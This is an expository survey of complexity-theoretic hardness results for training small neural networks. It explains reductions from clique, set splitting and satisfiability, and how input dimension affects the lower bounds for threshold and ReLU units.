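# Hardness results for training neural networks and their dependence on input dimension

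## The training problem and the ways of measuring its difficulty

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples as closely as possible. Engineers usually train with gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. This often works well, but in general it is not guaranteed to find the best weights. Researchers in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time problems require, study how long an algorithm must run if it has to find the best weights every time.

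Most known proofs concern very small networks, some with a single unit. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, call the problem "very simple and practically irrelevant", but also see it as a building block for understanding larger networks. Even at this size, the best weights can be very hard to find, and the difficulty depends heavily on the input dimension, which is how many numbers describe each example.

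### The network, the loss and the data

A data set has $n$ points, each consisting of a list $x$ of $d$ real numbers and a label $y$. A unit of the network multiplies the $d$ numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) adds a constant, called its bias, to the sum and outputs $[z]_+ = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the result. Both kinds of unit change behaviour at a hyperplane (a line when $d = 2$, a plane when $d = 3$), where a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1 and a ReLU begins to rise from zero.

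A network with one hidden layer feeds the same input to $k$ such units and combines their outputs. With ReLUs it computes

$$\phi(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,[w_j \cdot x + b_j]_+ ,$$

where $w_j$ holds the $d$ weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias, and $a_j$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. Allowing only two values for $a_j$ costs nothing, because any positive factor can move inside the unit: $3\max(0,z) = \max(0,3z)$.

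The loss measures how far a prediction $\hat{y}$ is from the label $y$. The most common choice is the squared error, $(\hat{y}-y)^2$. Froese and colleagues consider all losses of the form $|\hat{y}-y|^p$, including the limiting cases $p = 0$ and $p = \infty$. At $p = 0$ the total loss is the number of points whose labels the network doesn't predict exactly, and at $p = \infty$ it is the largest single error. Empirical risk minimisation means finding the weights that minimise the total loss on a given data set.

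Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so researchers study the problem of deciding, given the data and a target $\gamma$, whether any weights have a total loss of at most $\gamma$. A fast algorithm for minimising the loss would also solve this decision version quickly, by comparing the minimum with $\gamma$, so if the decision version is hard, minimisation is hard too. When $\gamma = 0$, the question is whether the network can fit every point exactly, which researchers also call the loading problem.

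Two ReLUs can perfectly fit three one-dimensional points at $x = 0, 1, 2$ with labels $0, 1, 0$, since $[x]_+ - [2x-2]_+$ takes exactly those values. One ReLU cannot fit them, because with a plus sign its output never rises and then falls, and with a minus sign its output is never above zero. Its lowest total squared error is $1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3$, which it achieves by outputting $1/3$ everywhere. So with $k = 1$, the answer to the decision question is no at $\gamma = 0.5$ and yes at $\gamma = 0.7$.

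Data are called realizable if some network of the given architecture fits them with zero error, and noisy otherwise. The three points above are realizable for two ReLUs but noisy for one, so whether data are noisy depends on the architecture, and noisy data need not contain measurement errors.

Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, assume $k < n$, because a network with at least as many ReLUs as data points can fit any labels, provided no input appears twice with different labels. Froese and colleagues also assume $n \geq d + 1$, because fewer points always lie in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, where an algorithm can work instead.

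Training is only a step towards learning, which means predicting well on new data from the same source. A proper learning algorithm must output a network of the given architecture, while an improper one may output any efficiently computable predictor, such as a polynomial or a much larger network. If training is hard, then so is proper learning, at least when the data may come from any distribution. Suppose each new data point is drawn at random from the $n$ training points. A network that predicts these draws as well as possible also has the smallest possible training loss, so a proper learner would solve the training problem. This argument fails for an improper learner, because a good predictor of some other form does not show whether any network with $k$ units does equally well.

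### Reductions and NP-hardness

The standard example of a hard problem in this field is clique. Given a graph with $N$ vertices and a number $q$, the problem is to decide whether the graph contains $q$ vertices that are all joined to one another. If the vertices are people and the edges are friendships, this means deciding whether there are $q$ people who are all friends with each other.

An algorithm is efficient, in the classical sense, if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that have such algorithms. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked efficiently, even if it is hard to find. Clique belongs to NP, because checking a proposed set of $q$ vertices requires looking at only $q(q-1)/2$ pairs. Whether P equals NP is unknown, though most researchers expect that it does not.

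Since nobody can prove outright that clique lies outside P, theorists compare problems with one another. A reduction is an efficient procedure that rewrites every instance of one problem as an instance of another with the same answer. Lampis (2021), in *Parameterized Complexity Theory*, gives an example that starts from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", each with at most three entries, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Lampis reduces it to the mirror image of clique, where the chosen vertices must have no edges between them. Swapping edges for non-edges gives the version for clique:

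1. Draw one vertex for each entry of each clause.
2. Join two vertices if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as $x$ and "not $x$" would.
3. Set $q$ to the number of clauses.

A clique of size $q$ then contains one entry from every clause, with no contradictions, and making those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment makes at least one entry true in each clause, and choosing one true entry from each gives a clique. A fast algorithm for clique would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and because Stephen Cook had proved that every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, it would solve all of those problems quickly too. Clique is therefore NP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

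To prove that training is hard, one starts from a problem already known to be hard, such as clique, and turns its graph into a data set and a target $\gamma$ that the network can reach exactly when the graph has a clique of the required size. A reduction in the other direction, from training to clique, would not show that training is hard.

Hardness of this kind does not extend easily to improper learning. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, point out that proving improper learning hard from P ≠ NP alone would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP that most theorists believe to be distinct. Such proofs therefore use other assumptions, typically about random instances of some problem.

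### When one of the numbers is small

NP-hardness is defined in terms of an instance's total size, but a clique instance has both a number of vertices $N$ and a clique size $q$, which may be small. Trying every set of $q$ vertices takes roughly $N^q$ steps. This is polynomial for each fixed $q$, about $N^2$ for pairs and $N^3$ for triangles, but the degree grows with $q$. Problems with such algorithms form the class XP.

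Some problems can be solved much faster than by brute force. Vertex cover asks for $q$ vertices that between them touch every edge of a graph. Cygan, Fomin and colleagues (2016) describe a simple method in *Parameterized Algorithms*. The algorithm picks any edge that no chosen vertex touches. One of the edge's two endpoints must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries both and continues from each. It stops after $q$ choices, so there are at most $2^q$ branches, with a modest amount of work in each. For $N = 1000$ and $q = 10$, they count about ten million operations, whereas brute force would have to check $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten vertices. Vertex cover is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), meaning that it can be solved in time $f(q)$ times a polynomial in the input size whose degree does not depend on $q$. The function $f$ may grow very fast.

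Other problems do not belong to XP unless P = NP. Gaspers (2016), in *Basics of Parameterized Complexity*, gives the example of colouring a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem is NP-hard even with three colours, so fixing the number of colours does not make it solvable in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Clique seems to lie between vertex cover and colouring in difficulty. It is in XP, but nobody has found an FPT algorithm for it. In the 1990s researchers adopted the working assumption that none exists, much as earlier theorists had assumed that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. A problem is W[1]-hard if clique reduces to it with a new parameter that may depend on $q$ but not on $N$. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for clique, and FPT would equal W[1].

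Lampis illustrates such a reduction with multicolored clique, where every vertex has one of $q$ colours and the clique must contain one vertex of each. The reduction makes $q$ copies of the original graph's vertex set, one per colour, and joins the copy of $u$ in one colour to the copy of $v$ in another whenever $u$ and $v$ are neighbours in the original graph. Two copies of the same vertex are never neighbours, so the new graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour exactly when the original has a clique of size $q$. The number of vertices grows from $N$ to $qN$, but the parameter is still $q$.

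For training, the parameter of interest is the input dimension $d$. A reduction from clique that gives each of the graph's $N$ vertices its own input coordinate, so that $d = N$, can prove that training is NP-hard, but it leaves open whether training is easy on low-dimensional data. To prove W[1]-hardness, the reduction must encode the whole graph in a data set whose dimension depends only on the clique size $q$.

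### Three strengths of lower bound

Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], W[1]-hardness shows that the exponent of $n$ must grow with $d$, but not how fast. To settle the rate, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cv}$ steps on formulas with $v$ variables. ETH implies that no algorithm solves clique in time $f(q)\,N^{o(q)}$, where $o(q)$ stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than $q$. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation.

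These ideas give lower bounds of three strengths for training. The last two columns give an example of a running time that each bound does not rule out, and its value for $n = 1000$ points in $d = 20$ dimensions.

| Lower bound | Assumption behind it | Running times it rules out | Example it permits | Steps at $n = 1000$, $d = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness | P ≠ NP | polynomial in $n$ and $d$ together | $2^d \cdot n$ | $10^9$ |
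| W[1]-hardness in $d$ | FPT ≠ W[1] | $f(d)$ times a fixed polynomial in $n$ | $n^{\sqrt{d}}$ | $3 \times 10^{13}$ |
| No $n^{o(d)}$ algorithm | ETH, in the original proofs | $f(d) \cdot n^{o(d)}$ | $n^{d/2}$ | $10^{30}$ |

Trying all possibilities, as the clique algorithm does, takes $n^d$ steps, which here is $10^{60}$. Gaspers converts such step counts into running times on a machine that carries out $2^{36}$ instructions a second, about 69 billion. An algorithm with $2^d \cdot n$ steps finishes in 15 milliseconds, while one with $n^d$ steps needs $4.6 \times 10^{41}$ years, far longer than the universe's age of around $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years. An NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm as fast as the first, so we can infer little from NP-hardness alone about data of moderate dimension. W[1]-hardness rules out that algorithm but not one with $n^{\sqrt{d}}$ steps, which takes about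 six minutes on the same machine. Only the strongest bound rules out both, but it leaves the constant in the exponent open. An algorithm with $n^{d/10}$ steps would be consistent with it and would need only a million steps at these sizes.

Each stronger conclusion also needs a stronger assumption. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP, and neither converse is known to hold. Refuting ETH would therefore not by itself refute the other two assumptions.

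The phrase "polynomial in the data size" is ambiguous, because the size of a data set depends on both the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, use it for a training algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ and $k$ are fixed, but it could also mean polynomial in $n$ and $d$ together. The distinction matters because a single ReLU can be trained under squared error in polynomial time for every fixed $d$, but Goel and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard when $d$ can grow with the data.

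Arora and colleagues also write that the exponential dependence on dimension cannot be removed unless P = NP. This is slightly too strong, because NP-hardness rules out only a polynomial dependence on $d$. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{d}} \cdot n$, which is less than exponential in $d$, would not contradict P ≠ NP.

All of these bounds concern the worst-case data set. Lampis, like the rest of the field, defines an algorithm's running time as the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size, so a few difficult inputs are enough to make a problem hard. The reductions construct such inputs from graphs or formulas, and real data such as photographs or medical records may not resemble them. The bounds are also asymptotic, so they describe how running time grows as $n$ and $d$ increase and establish nothing about a specific size, such as 1000 points in 20 dimensions. Gradient descent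 can therefore do well on real data without contradicting any of these theorems.

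## Threshold networks: the first hardness proofs, 1978 to 1992

The first hardness proofs concern threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. The labels are therefore also 0 or 1, and the loss is the number of points the network gets wrong. Points labeled 1 are called positive and those labeled 0 negative.

A single unit with weights $w$ and threshold $\theta$ fits the data exactly if $w \cdot x > \theta$ at every positive point and $w \cdot x \le \theta$ at every negative point. For any particular data set, these are $n$ linear inequalities in $d+1$ unknowns. Linear programming, the task of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, has algorithms that are polynomial in $n$ and $d$ together. Megiddo, in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability*, which appeared in 1988, uses a linear program with a margin $r$:

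$$\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x \ge \theta + r \ \text{(positive points)}, \quad w \cdot x \le \theta - r \ \text{(negative points)}, \quad -1 \le w_j \le 1 .$$

A hyperplane strictly separates the two classes exactly when the largest possible $r$ is positive. So one threshold unit is easy to train on realizable data, however large $d$ is. Training becomes hard if the data are noisy. It also becomes hard if the network has a second unit, even when the task is only to decide whether a perfect fit exists.

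### One unit on noisy data

If the corners $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ of a square are positive and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are negative, no line separates the classes, and a single unit can classify at most three of the four points correctly. With many points in many dimensions, it is much less obvious which points to misclassify.

In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied a geometric form of this question that came from political science. Each of $n$ voters has preferences on $d$ issues, represented by a point $P$ in $d$ dimensions. A political position is a direction $w$, and it appeals to the voters for whom $w \cdot P$ is positive, meaning that their points lie in the hemisphere centred on $w$. The problem is to find the direction that appeals to the most voters.

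An algorithm for training one unit would solve this problem if we gave it every voter's point with label 1 and $n+1$ copies of the origin with label 0. The unit outputs 0 at the origin only if $\theta \ge 0$, and a unit that gets the origin wrong makes $n+1$ errors, more than it could avoid by getting every voter's point right. If $\theta \ge 0$, the unit can output 1 only at points with $w \cdot P > 0$, and it outputs 1 at all of them when $\theta = 0$. The weight vector of the best unit therefore points towards the centre of the densest hemisphere.

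Johnson and Preparata proved the hemisphere problem NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and in NP. They reduced from MAX-2-SAT, a relative of 3-SAT that asks whether some assignment satisfies at least a given number of two-literal clauses. The direction $w$ has one coordinate for each variable, whose sign encodes true or false, and a reference coordinate that should be positive. Each clause becomes a point with 1 in the reference coordinate and, in the coordinate of each of its two variables, 4 if the variable appears plain or $-4$ if it is negated.

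If the variables' coordinates of $w$ are all 1 or $-1$ and the reference coordinate is 1.5, then $w \cdot P$ is $9.5$ for a clause with two true entries, $1.5$ for a clause with one and $-6.5$ for a clause with none, so the hemisphere contains exactly the satisfied clauses. Two other groups of points ensure that no other kind of direction does better. Points with $\pm 1$ in a variable's coordinate and 1 in the reference coordinate keep the reference value positive. Points with $\pm 4$ and $-2$ in the same coordinates keep each variable's coordinate of $w$ away from zero, because otherwise the hemisphere contains neither the point with $4$ nor the one with $-4$. Both groups have to outweigh the clauses, so Johnson and Preparata replace each of their points with many near-copies that differ only in some extra coordinates.

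The construction uses only the coordinates $-4, -2, -1, 0, 1$ and $4$, so the difficulty does not come from large or very precise numbers. But the dimension is larger than the number of variables in the formula, and Johnson and Preparata found an algorithm for low-dimensional data. The directions perpendicular to a data point form a hyperplane, and the $n$ hyperplanes divide the space of directions into regions. All directions in a region have the same points in their hemispheres. If points on the edge of a hemisphere count as inside it, then moving $w$ to the boundary of its region loses no points, so some best direction lies on one of the hyperplanes. The algorithm projects the data onto each hyperplane in turn and solves the resulting problem, which has one dimension fewer.

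Going down to one dimension in this way takes about $n^d$ steps. Stopping at two dimensions reduces the total to about $n^{d-1} \log n$, because sorting the points by angle then gives the best direction in about $n \log n$ steps. A slightly more complicated version handles hemispheres without their edges. Johnson and Preparata recommended the method when $d$ is "say 4 or less". For 1000 points it needs around $10^{10}$ steps in four dimensions and $10^{58}$ in twenty. The problem is therefore in XP with respect to $d$, but Johnson and Preparata did not settle whether the exponent has to grow with the dimension.

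### Networks of arbitrary shape

Interest in the hardness of training grew in the 1980s with backpropagation, which made gradient descent practical for networks with several layers. Backpropagation was often slow, and theorists wanted to know whether a better algorithm could exist. To study this, Judd (1988) formulated the loading problem in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*. Given a data set and a complete wiring diagram of a network, the task is to decide whether each unit's function can be chosen so that the network reproduces all the data.

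Judd proved this NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, a discussion of the book version of this work, lists several special cases that are still NP-complete:

- networks of depth at most two in which each unit has at most three inputs
- the task of getting only 67% of the data items right
- data items at most two bits long
- data sets of at most three items.

Three training items, or items of only two bits, contain very little information, so the difficulty in those cases must come from the wiring, which can be as large and irregular as the reduction requires. Judd also found network shapes that are easy to load. For networks of bounded depth, the difficulty depends on how the sets of units that feed different outputs overlap. Loading takes polynomial time if the graph of these overlaps is close enough to a tree, but it is NP-complete even when the graph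 is a simple two-dimensional grid. *Loading Deep Networks Is Hard* later showed that loading is also NP-complete for some regular networks of growing depth, a case Judd had left open.

Because the network is part of the input, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works for every network, but each individual network could still have a fast algorithm. An engineer who has already settled on a simple, regular design learns little from the theorem. Honavar similarly objected that it doesn't account for regularity in the data, such as similar inputs having similar outputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to algorithms that add units during training.

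### Three units and the set-splitting reduction

In 1988, Blum and Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that hardness does not depend on unusual wiring. Their network has $d$ binary inputs, two hidden threshold units that each receive all the inputs, and a threshold unit that combines the two hidden outputs. They proved that deciding whether this network can fit a data set exactly is NP-complete.

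In a restricted version of the problem, the output unit computes AND, so the network outputs 1 only when both hidden units do. Each hidden unit outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane, a region called a half-space. The problem is then to find two half-spaces that both contain every positive point, with each negative point outside at least one of them.

Blum and Rivest reduce from set splitting, which László Lovász had proved NP-complete. Given a set of elements and a list of subsets, the problem is to decide whether one can divide the elements into two parts, $S_1$ and $S_2$, so that no listed subset lies entirely within one part. For example, if the elements are dinner guests and the subsets are groups of friends, the problem is to decide whether the guests can sit at two tables without any group sitting entirely at one table.

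Number the elements from 1 to $d$ and give each its own input coordinate. The data set is then:

1. The origin, with a positive label.
2. For each element $i$, the unit vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, with a negative label.
3. For each subset $C$, its indicator vector, which has a 1 in the position of every member of $C$ and 0 elsewhere, with a positive label.

Suppose first that a split into $S_1$ and $S_2$ exists. Let the first half-space consist of the points with $a \cdot x > -\tfrac12$, where $a_i = -1$ if element $i$ is in $S_1$ and $a_i = d$ otherwise. The origin lies inside because $0 > -\tfrac12$. The unit vector $e_i$ of each element in $S_1$ lies outside because $a \cdot e_i = -1$. Now let $x$ be the indicator vector of a subset $C$. At least one member of $C$ is outside $S_1$ and contributes $d$ to $a \cdot x$, and the other members, at most $d-1$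 of them, contribute at least $-1$ each. Therefore $a \cdot x \ge d-(d-1) = 1$, and $x$ lies inside.

The same construction with $S_2$ gives the second half-space. Both half-spaces contain all the positive points. Since every element belongs to $S_1$ or $S_2$, each negative point lies outside one of the half-spaces, and the network fits the data.

For the other direction, suppose that two half-spaces, $a \cdot x > \alpha$ and $b \cdot x > \beta$, fit the data. Both contain the origin, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative. Let $S_1$ be the set of elements whose unit vectors lie outside the first half-space, meaning $a_i \le \alpha$, and let $S_2$ contain the rest. The unit vectors of the elements in $S_2$ must lie outside the second half-space, so $b_i \le \beta$.

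If some subset $C$ lay entirely within $S_1$, the sum at its indicator vector would be

$$\sum_{i \in C} a_i \;\le\; |C|\,\alpha \;\le\; \alpha ,$$

where the last step holds because $\alpha$ is negative. The indicator vector would then be outside the first half-space, although it is a positive point. The same argument with $b$ and $\beta$ shows that no subset lies within $S_2$, so $S_1$ and $S_2$ form a valid split.

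Blum and Rivest illustrate the construction with the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the subsets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Putting 1 and 3 in one part and 2 in the other splits both subsets. The recipe then gives the half-spaces $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 > -\tfrac12$ and $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 > -\tfrac12$. Their left-hand sides take these values at the six data points:

| Point | Comes from | Label | $-x_1+3x_2-x_3$ | $3x_1-x_2+3x_3$ |
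|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,0)$ | origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | element 1 | 0 | $-1$ | 3 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | element 2 | 0 | 3 | $-1$ |
| $(0,0,1)$ | element 3 | 0 | $-1$ | 3 |
| $(1,1,0)$ | subset $\{1,2\}$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $(0,1,1)$ | subset $\{2,3\}$ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both values exceed $-\tfrac12$ at the three positive points, and at each negative point one of them is below $-\tfrac12$. If we add the subset $\{1,3\}$, no split exists, because two of the three elements are always in the same part. No two half-spaces can then fit the data, by the second half of the proof.

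### Removing the AND restriction

In the original problem the output unit can be any threshold unit, so it can compute AND or OR, with either input negated, but not XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. The two hyperplanes divide space into four quadrants. The network can therefore fit the data if one quadrant contains all the points of one class and none of the other, or if a single hyperplane separates the classes.

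With this extra freedom, the reduction as it stands would fail. The negative points are exactly those with a single 1, so one hidden unit can detect inputs with two or more 1s, the other can detect the origin, and an output unit that computes OR then fits the data whether or not a split exists. For example, this network fits the data for the subsets $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, which have no split.

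Blum and Rivest prevent this by adding three coordinates and six points. The earlier points are zero in the new coordinates, and the new points are zero in all the earlier ones. In the new coordinates, the points $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ are positive, and $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$ are negative. These six points and the origin, which is positive, occupy seven of the eight corners of a cube.

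No quadrant can contain all four negative corners and none of the three positive ones. If one did, each positive corner would lie outside at least one of the quadrant's two half-spaces, so two of the three would lie outside the same half-space, and so would their midpoint. But the midpoint of any two positive corners is also the midpoint of two negative ones. For instance, $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$ is the midpoint of the positive corners $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ and of the negative corners $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The half-space contains both negative corners, so it must also contain their midpoint, a contradiction. The same argument shows that no single hyperplane separates the classes.

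The positive points must therefore fill one quadrant, as in the restricted problem. The new points don't get in the way of a solution that was valid before. If $a$ and $b$ solve the restricted problem, we can extend them to

$$a \cdot x + x_{d+1} + x_{d+2} - x_{d+3} > -\tfrac12, \qquad b \cdot x - x_{d+1} - x_{d+2} + x_{d+3} > -\tfrac12 .$$

The three extra terms cancel at the two new positive points. They sum to $-1$ in the first inequality at $(0,0,1)$ and to $-1$ in the second at the other three negative points, so each negative point is outside one half-space. The full example has 12 points in six dimensions, and the network can fit them if and only if the subsets can be split.

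### Changing the network or the inputs

Blum and Rivest list several variants that are also NP-complete. One is the same network with the two hidden units forced to have equal weights, so that only their thresholds differ. Another has $k$ hidden units and an AND at the output, where $k$ can be as large as any polynomial in $d$, such as $d^2$. In *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, Lin and Vitter (1991) proved hardness for a network with only two units, a hidden unit and an output unit that receives the hidden unit's output and all the original inputs. They reduced from the problem of confining the positive points to one quadrant, adding two coordinates to the inputs.

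Linear programming can train a single unit on realizable data, so training on such data becomes hard only with a second unit. Lin and Vitter called this gap between one unit and two "surprising". They also showed that even one unit is hard to train if the goal is to fit the data with as few non-zero weights as possible.

A different choice of network can make the difficulty disappear. If the output unit is replaced by one that computes XOR, training is still NP-complete, provided that the inputs can take three values instead of two. But Blum and Rivest point out that a single threshold unit can fit any data that this network fits, as long as it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. The reason is that XOR depends only on whether the points lie on the same side of both hyperplanes, which is the sign of

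$$(a \cdot x - \alpha)(b \cdot x - \beta).$$

Multiplying out this product gives a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products, plus a constant. If the original network has 100 inputs, a threshold unit that takes all these terms has roughly 5000, and linear programming can find its weights in polynomial time. The resulting predictor may not correspond to any XOR network, so this is an early example of avoiding hardness through improper learning.

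Blum and Rivest concluded that restricting attention to small or regular networks does not make perfect training tractable, but that a data set that is hard for one network may be easy for another, or with a different encoding of the inputs. They considered it important to find a suitable network and encoding for each problem. Their theorem covers only threshold units. They expected a similar result for sigmoids, which replace the sudden jump with a smooth rise, but had no proof.

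The theorem also does not apply to low-dimensional data. The reduction gives each element of the set-splitting instance its own coordinate, so $d$ is the number of elements plus three.

No reduction to binary data can show that training is hard in low dimension. A list of $d$ bits has only $2^d$ possible values, so an algorithm can find, in time that depends only on $d$, every function that the network can compute on them. It can then count each function's errors on the data. Training on binary inputs is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in $d$. The same is true of Johnson and Preparata's data, whose coordinates have six possible values. A proof of hardness in low dimension needs coordinates that take many different values.

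### Two hyperplanes, or many lines

Megiddo proved a closely related theorem in a 1986 report, before Blum and Rivest. It covers the same problem, fitting data with two half-spaces joined by AND, but allows arbitrary rational coordinates. The proof starts from a satisfiability problem and encodes true and false in the weights of the two half-spaces, $a \cdot x < 1$ and $b \cdot x < 1$.

For each variable $j$, the points $\pm\tfrac17 e_j$ are positive, so $a_j$ and $b_j$ must lie between $-7$ and $7$. The points $\pm\tfrac16 e_j$ are negative, so one of the two weights must be at least 6 and the other at most $-6$. The signs of the weights in $a$ therefore give a truth assignment, and those in $b$ give the opposite assignment.

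Each clause has six entries and becomes one more positive point. For a clause with six unnegated variables, this point requires $a_1 + \dots + a_6 > -30$. The sum is at most $-36$ if all six variables are false and more than $-29$ if at least one is true. The point imposes the same condition on $b$, where every variable has the opposite value. Megiddo therefore first rewrites the formula so that flipping all the variables never changes whether it is true. He replaces each original variable with the statement that exactly one of two new variables is true.

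The proof depends on the fractions $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac17$ and, as Blum and Rivest note, fails for binary inputs. It also uses one dimension per variable, so it doesn't settle whether training is hard on low-dimensional data.

Megiddo then turned to the plane, where $d = 2$, and asked whether $k$ straight lines can separate two sets of points, so that every pair of a positive and a negative point has at least one line between them. The lines correspond to $k$ threshold units, and the rest of the network may compute any function of their outputs. The problem is NP-complete when $k$ is part of the input.

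The proof builds on an earlier result by Megiddo and Arie Tamir about covering points with as few lines as possible. For a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses, every variable gets a grid of $m^2$ points, which $m$ lines can cover only row by row or column by column. One covering stands for true and the other for false. Each clause gets a point where three lines meet, one for each of its literals, so the chosen lines cover the point if at least one literal is true. Megiddo then splits every point into a positive and a negative point very close together, so that covering the original point becomes separating the pair. Further points around the outside force additional lines that separate the pairs from one another.

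The number of lines is at least the number of clauses times the number of variables, so the theorem applies to large networks on two-dimensional data. Comparable results for ReLU networks came more than thirty years later.

If both $k$ and $d$ are fixed, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. Megiddo shows this with the linear program for one hyperplane, which always has an optimal solution in which at most $d+1$ data points, along with a few weights equal to $1$ or $-1$, determine the hyperplane. This gives about $n^{d+1}$ candidates, up to a factor that depends on $d$, and about $n^{k(d+1)}$ ways to choose $k$ of them. The algorithm checks each choice against every pair of a positive and a negative point. For 1000 points, there are about $10^{18}$ choices for two lines in the plane and $10^{126}$ for two hyperplanes in 20 dimensions.

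### Whether the exponent must grow

As of 1992, the known algorithms for one unit on noisy data and for two units on realizable data both had running times with the dimension $d$ in the exponent of $n$, and the hardness proofs did not explain why. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (Giannopoulos, Knauer and Rote, 2009) explained this by proving both problems W[1]-hard with respect to $d$.

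Their version of the one-unit problem is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of linear inequalities, and the proof is short. Take a graph with vertices numbered from 1 to $N$, and suppose we want a clique of size $q$. Use $q$ unknowns $x_1, \dots, x_q$, one for each member of the clique, and write down two kinds of equations:

- $x_i = v$, for every unknown $x_i$ and every vertex $v$
- $(x_i - u) + N(x_j - v) = 0$, for every pair $i < j$ and every edge between $u$ and $v$, taken in both orders.

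Any choice of the unknowns satisfies at most $q$ equations of the first kind, and exactly $q$ only if every $x_i$ is the number of a vertex. In that case, $x_i - u$ is smaller than $N$ in size. An equation of the second kind requires this difference to be a multiple of $N$, so it must be zero, and the equation holds only if $x_i = u$ and $x_j = v$. Each pair of unknowns therefore satisfies one such equation if its two vertices are neighbours and none otherwise. Some choice satisfies $q + q(q-1)/2$ equations (six for a triangle) if and only if the graph has a clique of size $q$.

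The reduction replaces each equation with two opposite inequalities, such as $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_1 \ge 5$. At least one of the two always holds, and both hold only when the equation does. The number of unknowns is $q$ however large the graph is, because each vertex is encoded as a value of a coordinate rather than given its own coordinate. Giannopoulos and colleagues also cite a result that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ and the number of inequalities that must be given up, taken together, so the hard cases are those in which even the best unit makes many errors.

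For two hyperplanes, the reduction starts from the independent set problem, which asks for $q$ vertices of a graph, no two of which are neighbours. The data lie in $2q$ dimensions, split into $q$ mutually perpendicular planes. Each plane contains a ring of points around the origin, with the origin in one class and the ring in the other. A hyperplane can cut off at most half of each ring from the origin, so the two hyperplanes must each cut off one half of every ring. The position of the cut in each ring encodes one chosen vertex, and extra points near the origin rule out cuts that would select two neighbours or the same vertex twice.

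Giannopoulos and colleagues also ruled out running times of $n^{o(d)}$ for both problems, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis was an open conjecture in 2009, and OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The W[1]-hardness proofs do not depend on it.

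## Sigmoid and piecewise-linear units, 1993 to 2002

Gradient descent cannot train a threshold unit, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the output exactly as it was and so gives no hint of which way to move. Backpropagation needs units that rise gradually. The usual choice in the 1990s was the standard sigmoid,

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through $\tfrac12$ at $z=0$.

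Blum and Rivest expected their theorem to extend to sigmoids. One half of the argument does, because a sigmoid with large weights closely imitates a threshold unit. If the sets can be split, a sigmoid network can therefore also classify the data correctly. The other half is harder to extend because a sigmoid network can compute many functions that a threshold network cannot, and one of them might fit the data even when no split exists.

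### Functions that make loading trivial

DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, pointed out that the answer to Blum and Rivest's question depends on the activation function. Sontag had earlier constructed smooth, bounded, sigmoid-like functions with which a three-node network can fit any data set. For such a unit, the loading problem can be decided in constant time because weights that fit the data always exist.

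A simple construction shows how this can happen. It starts with a sigmoid $g$ that satisfies $g(z)+g(-z)=1$, as the standard one does, and adds a very faint ripple $r$ that is symmetric about zero. Two hidden units with opposite weights and biases then add up to $1+2r(z)$, so the output unit can detect the ripple's sign at $z$. The ripple is built so that every finite pattern of signs occurs somewhere along the whole numbers. For any data with rational coordinates and no contradictory labels, some choice of weights sends the points to different whole numbers, and a shift in the bias then moves them to a stretch where the signs match the labels.

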